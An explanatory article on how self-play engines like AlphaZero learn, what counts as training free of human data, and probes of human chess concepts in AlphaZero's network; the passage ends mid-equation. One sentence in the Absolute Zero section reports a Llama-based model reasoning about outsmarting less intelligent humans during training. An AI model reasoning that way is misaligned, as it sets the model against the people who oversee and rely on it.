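# What self-play game engines learn without human data

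## How a game engine learns from playing itself

A self-play engine learns a game by playing against copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known example, AlphaZero, from the London laboratory DeepMind. AlphaZero starts with random moves, plays millions of games of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, and ends up stronger than the best human players. Its training uses no human game records, demonstrations, labels, text or opponents, although people still supply the rules and the design.

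Does an engine that never saw a human game hold any model of human players, meaning their typical errors, habits and levels of skill? Does it still learn the concepts humans use to understand the game? The first question matters because some AI safety researchers, including Kumar and Garrabrant, are cautious about AI designs that rely on models of people, and training without human data looks like a way to avoid such models. The second matters because other researchers hope to check what a system has learned by examining its concepts, which is much harder if those concepts are not human ones.

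An engine could learn a very human concept of king safety and still learn nothing about how a nervous club player defends a king. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported that the program had found openings and patterns of king safety familiar from human play, along with strategies of its own. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, divide chess knowledge into what humans and the machine share, what only humans have and what only the machine has. The size of each part depends on what the training rewards, so we describe the training first.

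### From a position to a move

AlphaZero's central component is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Its input is a position $s$. For chess this is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8, which record where every type of piece stands now and where it stood over the seven preceding half-moves, along with castling rights, repetitions and move counts. From this the network computes two outputs:

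$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. The value $v$ is a single number that estimates the result of the game for the side to move, on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

The engine could just play the move with the highest probability, but it does something better first. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search (search, from here on), which explores sequences of moves and keeps a record of how they turn out. One search consists of several hundred simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of positions explored so far, and at every position on the way it takes the move $a$ with the highest total of $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

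$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

This rule comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. $N(s,a)$ is the visit count, the number of simulations that have taken move $a$ from position $s$, and the sum under the root adds up the visits to every legal move $b$ in that position. $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the policy gave the move before any search. $Q(s,a)$ is the average of the network's values for positions reached through that move. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight given to exploration.

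$Q$ is higher for moves that have worked out well so far, while $U$ is higher for moves with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to a move lowers its $U$, so the search chooses a move it first tried only for its high prior less often unless its $Q$ is also high.

Eventually the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once, producing a value $v$ and priors for the moves available from it. The program then goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count and uses $v$ to update each move's average $Q$, from the point of view of the side that made the move. Then the next simulation begins. The same network supplies both sides' moves throughout, which strongly affects what an engine can represent about an opponent.

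When the simulations run out, the visit counts become a new set of probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice of move is. At $\tau = 1$, the engine picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, which gives varied games. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it almost always plays the most visited move.

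### What the network trains towards

The engine plays both sides of a game in this way until the game ends, and the rules then fix the result $z$: +1, 0 or −1, again from the point of view of the side to move. Every position from the game goes into storage with its search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the result $z$. Training draws batches of stored positions and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

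$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the value the network computed. The second, the cross-entropy, is the sum of each search probability times the logarithm of the matching policy probability, with the sign flipped. It is smallest when the policy equals the search probabilities. The third is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant $c$ (unrelated to $c_{\text{puct}}$), and it discourages large parameters, which limits overfitting. Gradient descent changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. The updated network then plays the next games.

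All of the improvement depends on the search probabilities being better than the policy that guided the search. Silver and colleagues found in AlphaGo Zero that moves chosen using these probabilities are usually much stronger. The network learns to produce immediately what previously took hundreds of simulations, so the next search starts from a better guess and looks further. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, the host says in the introduction that the search suggests a strictly better move every time. "Usually" is safer, since a search built on poor value estimates can lead away from a good move. But the interview is right that the main advantage of search is that it gives a separate target for each decision, whereas a game result is one number for perhaps a hundred decisions and doesn't show which were good.

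Suppose, for example, that a position has three candidate moves, the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1, and the average values $Q$ stay fixed during the search. In a real search, they change as the tree grows.

| Move | Prior | Average value $Q$ | Visits after 100 simulations | Visits after 800 simulations | Training target ($\tau = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 39 | 149 | 0.19 |
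| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 59 | 641 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.05 | 2 | 10 | 0.01 |

Move A has the most visits for roughly the first thirty simulations because its prior is twice that of B. After that, the search favours B because of its higher value, and B ends with four fifths of the visits. The network's priors for the three moves were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and training now pushes them towards the visit shares of 0.19, 0.80 and 0.01. For this position, the cross-entropy term is 1.09 before the update and would reach its minimum of 0.55 if the policy matched the target exactly.

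If the value output for the position was 0.10 and the side to move went on to win, the value term is $(1 - 0.10)^2 = 0.81$, and the training step raises $v$. If that side had lost, the term would have been $(-1 - 0.10)^2 = 1.21$, and the step would have lowered $v$. One result is a poor estimate of a position's value, but over very many games these adjustments average out, bringing $v$ close to the expected result.

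A move with a tiny prior gets almost no visits, so its target stays tiny too, and the engine might never learn that the move is good. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root of each search, weighting the network's own probability at 75 per cent and the noise at 25 per cent. If the noise put 0.80 on move C, its prior would rise from 0.10 to 0.275. The search would then visit C more often, though it could still reject the move.

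The loss has no term for playing like a person, predicting what a person would do, or learning concepts of any kind. Everything the network comes to represent about the game is there because it helped the network match the search or predict the result.

### Inside a chess network

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines what a chess network of this type learned. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author. The main body of the network has 20 layers. Each is a residual block, which adds a computed correction to its input and sets negative results to zero. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given position. Each layer has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total. After the twentieth layer the network splits into two short branches, one for the policy and one for the value.

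Each filter in a block covers only a square and its immediate neighbours. Information about distant pieces, such as a bishop attacking the far corner, must pass through several layers to cross the board, so it makes sense to ask where in the network knowledge appears as well as whether it does.

The training ran for one million gradient steps, compared with 700,000 for the original AlphaZero, and each step used 4,096 positions. The engine chose every self-play move after a search of 800 simulations. McGrath and colleagues also mixed random noise into the prior move probabilities, giving the noise a weight of 25 per cent. The noise came from a Dirichlet(0.3) distribution, which tends to favour a few moves. For the first thirty half-moves of a game, the engine picked moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them, and after that it always played the most visited move.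 In four games out of five, it resigned if its expected score fell to 5 per cent or less.

Every thousand steps, the program saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and switched to the newer network for its self-play games. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out when the network learned something. They can also compare runs with different seeds, the random starting points for training. These runs share the method and the rules but none of their games, so a feature that appears in both of two runs is unlikely to be an accident of one. McGrath and colleagues trained a second network partly for this reason.

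To look for human knowledge they needed a definition of a concept that a computer could apply. Theirs is broad: a concept is any function that assigns a number to a position. "Has both bishops" is one, with the value 1 or 0. They programmed 116 concepts themselves, for specific features such as the arrangement of the pawns. Broader ones, such as material, mobility and king safety, came from the evaluation code of Stockfish, a chess engine into which strong players and programmers had written their understanding of the game by hand. A few of these terms need a word of explanation:

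- Material is the worth of the pieces that each side has left. By the usual count a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, though Stockfish also adjusts for where the pieces stand.
- Mobility measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's.
- King safety measures how well a king is sheltered from attack.
- An opening is a sequence of first moves. Many have names and a large literature.

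A linear probe tests whether a concept's value can be predicted from the activations of a layer. It computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with the weights chosen to bring the total as close as possible to the concept's value. McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored them on positions not used in the fitting. For concepts that vary by degree, the score is $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

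The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then tell us about the probe rather than the network. Even with a simple probe, a high score shows only that the information is there in an accessible form. The network may not use it, or may be computing something else that is correlated with it. A low score is not conclusive either, because the activations can contain a concept in a form that no weighted sum recovers. Schut and colleagues, who also look for concepts as directions in the activations, call this linearity a strong assumption and defend it by its success in many other networks.

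### From human games to none

DeepMind's first strong Go programs learned from people. AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, had two networks. One estimated who would win. Its developers trained the other to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through self-play. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that the first stage of this training used thousands of amateur and professional games. A later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Another, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

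AlphaGo Zero used no human games and began with random parameters. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, which trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat Master by 89 to 11. The match with Master is better evidence about the effect of human data, because Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features.

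Silver and colleagues also rated these programs on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters and a 200-point gap gives the stronger player about a 75 per cent chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 and Master 4,858. Under the usual Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero should score about 87 per cent against Master, which is close to the actual match result. AlphaGo Zero's network reached only 3,055 when it played its most probable move each time without any search. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points, so a probe of the network alone examines a much weaker player than the one that won the matches.

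AlphaZero, announced in a December 2017 paper, applied the method to chess and shogi. It allowed for draws and did not use the symmetry of the Go board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight versions of every training position. It also updated a single network continuously, whereas in AlphaGo Zero a new network generated games only after beating the old one by a set margin. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games on several thousand of Google's specialised processors. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published a year later by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, evaluated AlphaZero more fully. The table gives its results in both papers.

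| Game | Opponent | 2017 paper, 100 games each | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 won, 72 drawn, 0 lost | 155 won, 839 drawn, 6 lost |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 won, 2 drawn, 8 lost | 91.2% won |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 won, 40 lost | 61% won |

AlphaZero's 2018 chess result against Stockfish is more reliable than its 2017 one. In 2017 both programs had exactly one minute for every move. The 2018 match ran to a thousand games, with three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move, and AlphaZero also beat a newer Stockfish and a variant with a strong library of openings. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The 2018 paper also reports that all independent training runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on one lucky run.

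According to Eric Jang, a guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast, David Wu's open-source Go engine KataGo cut by a factor of 40 the computation needed to train a strong Go player without human data in 2020. Jang estimates that a strong Go program now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing.

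## What counts as training without human data

The title of the AlphaGo Zero paper ends in "without Human Knowledge". McGrath and colleagues make a narrower claim about AlphaZero, that it "has never been exposed to human data". An engine can train without human data and still depend on human knowledge, because people write down the game's rules, choose the network and decide what it receives as input. How much this matters depends on what people can pass on to the engine through these choices.

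### Six routes

People can enter an engine's training by six routes:

- Game records. The engine learns to copy or judge moves that people made. The original AlphaGo began this way, and so did DeepChess, a program that learned to compare positions from a database of expert games.
- Human opponents. An engine that learns from games on a public server can find out which traps people fall into, even if nobody gives it a database.
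- Human judgements. Someone labels positions as good or bad, or writes a formula that does so, like the hand-written evaluation code in Stockfish.
- Hand-built input features. Programmers compute something useful from the board and give the network the answer. NeuroChess, an early learning program, took 175 such features as its input.
- Rules and design. This covers the rules of the game, the encoding of the board, the network's architecture and tuned settings such as the search constants.
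- Human text. A language model may have read millions of pages by people before its training on a game or a puzzle begins.

An engine trains without human data if it does not learn from human game records, human opponents, human judgements or human-written text. A hand-written evaluation function counts as a human judgement if the network trains on its scores. People may still provide the rules and input features and make design choices.

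Something counts as human data if it would be different had people played differently under the same rules. If chess players had always favoured other openings and made other typical blunders, the game records, the chess books and the opponents on the server would be different. The knight would still move the same way, so the rules don't count as human data.

Features and evaluation functions are harder to classify. Whether a piece is under attack follows from the rules, but programmers make it an input feature because people have found it useful. A hand-written evaluation contains more human judgment, because its weights are people's opinions about how much each feature is worth. An engine trained on those scores learns human ideas about chess, so it can't show whether those ideas would arise without human help, though it still learns very little about how amateurs make mistakes.

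An engine that learns from another engine's games or scores also inherits whatever human input went into that engine. Deciding whether it trained without human data therefore requires tracing its training data back to the source.

### What AlphaZero still takes from people

Silver and colleagues list five pieces of domain knowledge in AlphaZero. The network's inputs and outputs are grids that match the board. The search uses the exact rules to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. Some of the grids also encode rules, such as those for castling and promotion. The exploration noise depends on the typical number of legal moves in each game. Chess and shogi games that exceed a maximum length, based on the length of a typical game, end as draws.

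Silver and colleagues don't say where the two "typical" figures came from, so they might have come from human games. Even then, they would be only two numbers per game and contain hardly any information about the players. AlphaZero has no opening book, no endgame tables and no hand-written evaluation. Apart from the noise, its search and training settings are the same for all three games. The encoding of moves doesn't matter much. When DeepMind replaced the grids for chess and shogi moves with a flat list, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

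AlphaGo Zero's list is similar, but adds the symmetry of the Go board. Both engines score their Go training games with the Tromp-Taylor system. Silver and colleagues chose it for AlphaGo Zero because the scoring rules people use aren't well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. They also removed a ban, based on human advice and kept by every earlier program, on filling in one's own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive). An automatic procedure tuned the search settings to improve results in self-play.

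The AlphaGo Zero paper uses human games, but not to train the engine. DeepMind trained a separate network on them for comparison, and measured how well four network designs predicted professional moves. Even if that measurement had decided which design to use, a choice among four options would have passed on at most two bits of information from the human games. McGrath and colleagues also used positions from human games, but only to probe networks already trained by self-play.

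### Engines near the line

KataGo has far more human knowledge built in than AlphaZero. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, started it from random play without outside games, but half of its 18 input grids hold facts that a Go player would otherwise have to work out. Some count a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. Others mark ladders, in which a player captures stones through a series of inescapable threats, or areas that an algorithm can prove safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes. DeepMind (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's input as only the black and white stones.

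Ladders show why this distinction is important. They are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. KataGo receives the ladder grids as input from its first game, so a ladder concept inside KataGo is poor evidence of what self-play teaches.

In Wu's training runs of about two days, removing the Go-specific input features and two small endgame shortcuts lowered KataGo's rating from 1,329 to 1,168. The full version had reached 1,168 in roughly two thirds of the time. KataGo can learn without the features, but more slowly. It also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game and what the score will be. The rules determine both targets from finished self-play games, so no human judgment is needed. Wu's training therefore uses no human data, even though human Go concepts are part of the input.

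*Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of network in Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's method. T networks train by self-play, and J networks train on the records of the T networks' games. The J networks were stronger and played in tournaments. A J network isn't strictly a self-play engine, because another network played its training games, but its training still uses no human data because the T networks produced those games by self-play. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a derived approach, Deus X, that first learned from games between other strong players. Its training counts as free of human data only if none of those players were people.

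MuZero, from Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), takes even less from people than AlphaZero. One part of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change after a given move. The search looks ahead using only these predictions instead of the rules. The rules still determine which moves are legal in the actual position and who has won the game. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi, so an engine can search without the rules. This changes little about whether training counts as human-free, because the rules contain almost nothing about human play.

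Whether Stockfish counts as trained without human data depends on the version. In 2020 its developers added a neural network, and the first versions learned to reproduce scores from Stockfish's own search, which relied on the hand-written evaluation. Human opinions about king safety and mobility therefore reached the network through its labels. McGrath and colleagues took many of their test concepts from that same code, so finding those concepts in an early Stockfish network would be close to circular. The developers later turned to data from Leela's self-play games, which don't have this problem, but a network trained on a mixture of the two is not human-free.

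DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess transformer plays at grandmaster level without search. It learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions from games that people played online. It wasn't trained to predict the human moves, but those moves produced the positions, so a large enough collection shows which openings people prefer and which blunders they make. The loss doesn't reward the network for learning these patterns, but its training is concentrated on the positions that people reach.

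In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed this transformer and found human concepts in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. This result can't show that such concepts arise without human data. The paper also reports that the transformer falls to nearly amateur strength in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. The drop is consistent with a network that depends on familiar positions, but a self-play engine trained only on games from the normal starting position might get worse too.

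Every engine below gets its rules and design from people, so the table covers the other routes.

| Engine | Human games or opponents | Human judgements as labels | Hand-built input features | Human text | Human-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | No | No | Yes |
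| KataGo (2019 runs) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leela, T networks | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Leela, J networks | No | No | No | No | Yes, through T networks |
| Stockfish's first networks (2020) | No | Yes, through its evaluation code | No | No | No |
| DeepMind's searchless transformer | Yes, for positions | No | No | No | No |

### Marcus's objection

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that DeepMind overstated how little its engines started with. His target is the phrase *tabula rasa*, or blank slate, which appears in both the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers. He writes cognition as a function of four things:

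$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. In a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ would be tiny, perhaps a single rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

AlphaGo Zero started with a good deal of human knowledge built in. Its programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the structure of the board, the method for exploiting symmetry, and convolution, which applies the same small filter across the board so that the network can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. Marcus adds that the programmers knew what Go required. Most of the paper's seventeen authors were very familiar with the game, and one, Fan Hui, was the European champion.

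Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games. That system had no rules, symmetry method or tree search, and received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He assumes that it would have failed at Go, and infers that part of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from its extra structure. He also suspects that DeepMind tested the Atari system on Go and did not report the failure, but his only reason is that the test would have been easy to run.

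Marcus is right that these engines don't start from a blank slate, but some of the built-in features he listed have proved unnecessary. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetry of the board, and MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games with one algorithm, without using the games' rules in its search. Wu trained a single KataGo network on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, under varying rules, although Marcus had doubted that such an engine could switch board sizes without retraining from scratch. But all these engines kept convolution and tree search, which Marcus considered the most important pieces, so his main argument has held up fairly well.

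That argument is about $a$, $r$ and $k$, however, while human-free training restricts $e$. The engine's experience must not come from people, but programmers can make its algorithms as clever as they like. A tree search counts visits and averages values, and the convolutional network in AlphaGo Zero follows designs for recognising images. Neither contains information about how people play. They might still help explain why an engine arrives at human-like concepts, since a filter that covers neighbouring squares favours some patterns over others.

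The rules are probably AlphaZero's largest remaining source of information about people, because people made them for their own use. In chess, for example, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and one of AlphaZero's input grids tracks progress towards that limit. An extremely shrewd reader of the rules might guess that the players have limited patience. But it's hard to see how anyone could infer from this the mistakes a club player makes in a rook endgame, and AlphaZero's loss function doesn't reward trying to.

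Hand-built features carry a little more information about people, since they show what people pay attention to, and a hand-written evaluation also shows how much they value it. Neither shows when people fail to follow their own advice. An engine needs records of human behaviour to learn that, and even a set of positions from human games, without the moves played from them, contains some of this information.

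### "Zero data" after pretraining

Researchers have since applied the word "zero" to language models as well as board games. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues train one model to both invent and solve programming problems, so no person has to write any. Some problems ask for the output of a program, some for an input that would produce a given output, and some for the program itself. A Python interpreter checks the answers, much as the rules of chess determine who has won. If the model solves a problem in a fraction $\bar{r}$ of its attempts, it earns a reward of $1 - \bar{r}$ for proposing it, but nothing if it always succeeds or always fails. For example, a problem that it solves one time in four earns 0.75. This encourages the model to propose problems that are hard but solvable.

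Zhao and colleagues' procedure resembles self-play, but AlphaZero starts with random parameters, whereas they start with language models such as Qwen2.5, which had already trained on an enormous amount of human text. "Zero data" describes only the last stage of training. The text in the earlier stage includes people explaining, arguing, deceiving each other and making mistakes, and a model has to learn a good deal about people to predict it well. The later reward for solving programming problems has no term that would remove this knowledge.

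By the test for engines, Absolute Zero is not human-free, because it starts with a language model already trained on human text. The paper includes an example that shows the influence of that text. During training, a version built on Meta's Llama model reasoned about outsmarting less intelligent humans, although its task was to devise a programming problem. A language-model counterpart of AlphaZero would have to begin from random parameters.

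## Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero trains without human data, so any human concept in its network must have come from the rules, its design and its own games. Networks that classify photographs or predict text also contain features that people recognise, such as mountain tops or grammatical structure, but those networks learned from material that people made and often labelled. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it learned without such material, and because with search it plays far better than any person. They investigated which human chess concepts its network contains, in which layers, and when they appear during training.

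### Fitting the probes

Stockfish 8 supplied 93 of the concepts, with separate versions for each side, for the difference between the sides, and for the middlegame and endgame. McGrath and colleagues chose this old release because chess writers had already compared AlphaZero's play with it in detail. Their own 116 concepts are mostly counts and yes-or-no questions, such as how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file, whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces at once, and whether a side can take the opposing queen.

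The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a large archive of human play. For each graded concept, the researchers used 100,000 positions to fit the probe, another 30,000 to tune it, and a separate 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, which left about 50,000 positions for fitting the rarest one.

Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the activations of one layer for one position. The probe computes

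$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b \quad \text{(graded concepts)}, \qquad g(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b) \quad \text{(yes-or-no concepts)}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If $c_n$ is the concept's true value in position $n$, fitting the probe means finding the $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ that minimise

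$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\Big)$$

The first part of the loss is the average squared error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero, so the probe can use only a small share of the activations. Without this penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit chance patterns in the training positions.

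For graded concepts the score on the test positions is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \big(c_m - g(\mathbf{z}_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m \big(c_m - \bar{c}\big)^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average. Suppose that three positions have mobility scores of 2, 4 and 6, and a probe predicts 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2, the squared distances from the average add up to 8, and $r^2$ is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the fraction of correct answers minus one. Guessing scores 0, and a probe that is right nine times in ten scores 0.8.

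McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every concept at every layer and at many checkpoints. They used the same positions and fitting procedure each time, so any change in the score between checkpoints must come from the network.

The researchers also ran two controls. In one, they fitted the probe to the network's input instead of its activations. A network can't add information about a position to what the input contains; it can only make that information easier to extract. If a probe does better on a layer than on the input, the network has done this for the concept being probed. Many concepts passed this test.

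In the other control, the probe had to predict a random number assigned to each position. The position holds no information about that number, so success would have pointed to a fault in the procedure. Early checkpoints are also a useful comparison because an almost untrained network has as many activations as a trained one. The number of activations alone therefore can't explain a score that rises during training.

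### Which concepts appear, and where

Many concepts start to become predictable at around 32,000 steps, 3 per cent of the way through training. Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, starts to become more predictable after 16,000 steps, and its predictability levels off at about 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results. The table shows how much the concepts differ.

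| Concept | What it measures | How well the probes predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Overall evaluation of the position | Poorly at first, then $r^2$ above 0.75 from layer 10 after 64,000 steps |
| Queen capture | Whether a side can take the opposing queen | Well, improving over the early layers |
| Threats | Attacks on pieces, weighted by importance | Best in an early layer, much worse later |
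| Imbalance | Which kinds of piece each side has, with a bonus for a pair of bishops, for example | Best in an early layer, much worse later |
| One side's material | Pieces on the 1, 3, 3, 5, 9 scale | Very well in every layer, even before training |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | Own pawns on the same colour of square as one's only bishop | Poorly everywhere |

An $r^2$ of 0.75 for the total score is impressive for a weighted sum of a few activations, but it doesn't mean that AlphaZero's activations encode every part of Stockfish's evaluation. Material probably accounts for much of the variation in that score, so a probe could reach a fairly high $r^2$ using material alone.

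The decline in scores for threats and imbalance in later layers is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use these concepts as intermediate results and then discard them, or may later encode them in a form that no weighted sum recovers. In either case, anyone who looked only at the last layer would have missed them. The scores for threats may also be modest because Stockfish's term depends on how much its programmers thought each threat was worth, and the network could detect every threat but weigh them differently. Probes for specific threats, such as queen capture, do much better.

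The low scores for pawn concepts may be due more to the probes than to the network. A side can have eight pawns spread over many squares, so a probe that counts them needs many weights, which the penalty discourages. The penalty also affects the scores for material. The difference in material between the two sides is a weighted sum of the input, so a probe without a penalty could compute it perfectly before the network had any training. The penalised probe can predict it only after the network is trained, and does better in deeper layers. So the network seems to gather the material difference into a few activations, which this kind of probe detects best.

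### Positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They looked at the worst 0.05 per cent of test positions, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

When Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White can take back, White is nine points behind on the usual count, but only until the next move. Stockfish's evaluation code doesn't need to allow for the recapture, because its search looks further ahead during exchanges and applies the evaluation once they are over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the recapture into account. The probe learned to match Stockfish's score as closely as it could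 from activations that already reflected the likely loss of Black's queen.

The 12 positions also have similar activations, and they appear close together when a standard method plots them in two dimensions. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the researchers tried, and they didn't adjust the cutoff, so they are unlikely to have found the pattern by searching for one. The pattern suggests that the probe picks up the network's own evaluation, which overlaps with Stockfish's but doesn't copy it, though the evidence is only 12 positions from one probe.

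### Predicting the value from concepts

McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction and tried to predict the network's value output from human concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{c} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is a list of concept values for a position, and $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, the same range as AlphaZero's value output. If a pawn had a weight of 0.2 and a rook a weight of 1.0, a lead of one pawn would give a predicted value of 0.20 and a lead of one rook 0.76. The researchers fitted new weights for each checkpoint, which shows how the value output's relation to each concept changed during training.

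In one version, the concepts were only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, the weights had settled close to the textbook values that beginners learn. The other version used six Stockfish terms, scaled to make their weights comparable. Material began to matter at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000, around when probes began to find many of these concepts in the activations. Space (the number of safe squares a side has behind its centre pawns) came late and had a low weight. Imbalance contributed almost nothing, which is consistent with its decline in the later layers.

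These weights describe the network's output, not how the network computes it. Any accurate estimate of who will win has to rise when a side gains a rook, however the estimate is made. The concepts are also correlated with each other and with factors not on the list, so a weight on king safety could partly reflect the effect of another factor.

Vladimir Kramnik found a similar order by studying games between checkpoints before he saw any of the measurements. He looked at a random sample of 100 games from each of three matches. The version from 16,000 training steps lost to the version from 32,000 because it misjudged material in complicated exchanges. The version from 64,000 steps was better at king safety, and the one from 128,000 was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. The matches show that the engine had become better at handling these features in play, as well as at representing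 them.

Kramnik also thought that tactical skill, which depends on short forcing sequences, came before positional skill. To check this, the researchers had checkpoints play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the engine gained 365 Elo points in the tactical games and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 in the tactical games and 123 in the quiet ones. These differences are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

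### Does the network use these concepts?

A probe for king safety could succeed even if the network tracked only how many pieces stand near each king, since the two are related in most games. Testing the probe on new positions guards against overfitting, but not against mistaking a related feature for king safety.

The usual way to isolate a concept's effect is to change that concept and hold everything else fixed. This is difficult in chess because changing one concept can change another. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers can alter the network's activations instead of the position, but they then risk creating combinations that no real position would produce, in which case the network's output might mean very little.

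Schut and colleagues altered AlphaZero's activations. They took 100 positions for each of 14 themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles grouped by theme. The themes include the knight outpost, a square from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away, and the open file, a column without pawns. Because a strategic plan takes several moves, they ran a search from each position and compared the line of play it selected with a clearly worse one. For each theme they looked for a concept vector $\mathbf{v}$, a direction in the activations along which the selected lines scored higher than the worse ones. In the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value branches, these vectors ranked the two lines correctly in 92 per cent of comparisons on positions held back for testing.

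To amplify a concept, the researchers replaced the activations $\mathbf{z}$ with

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z} + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\,\mathbf{v}$$

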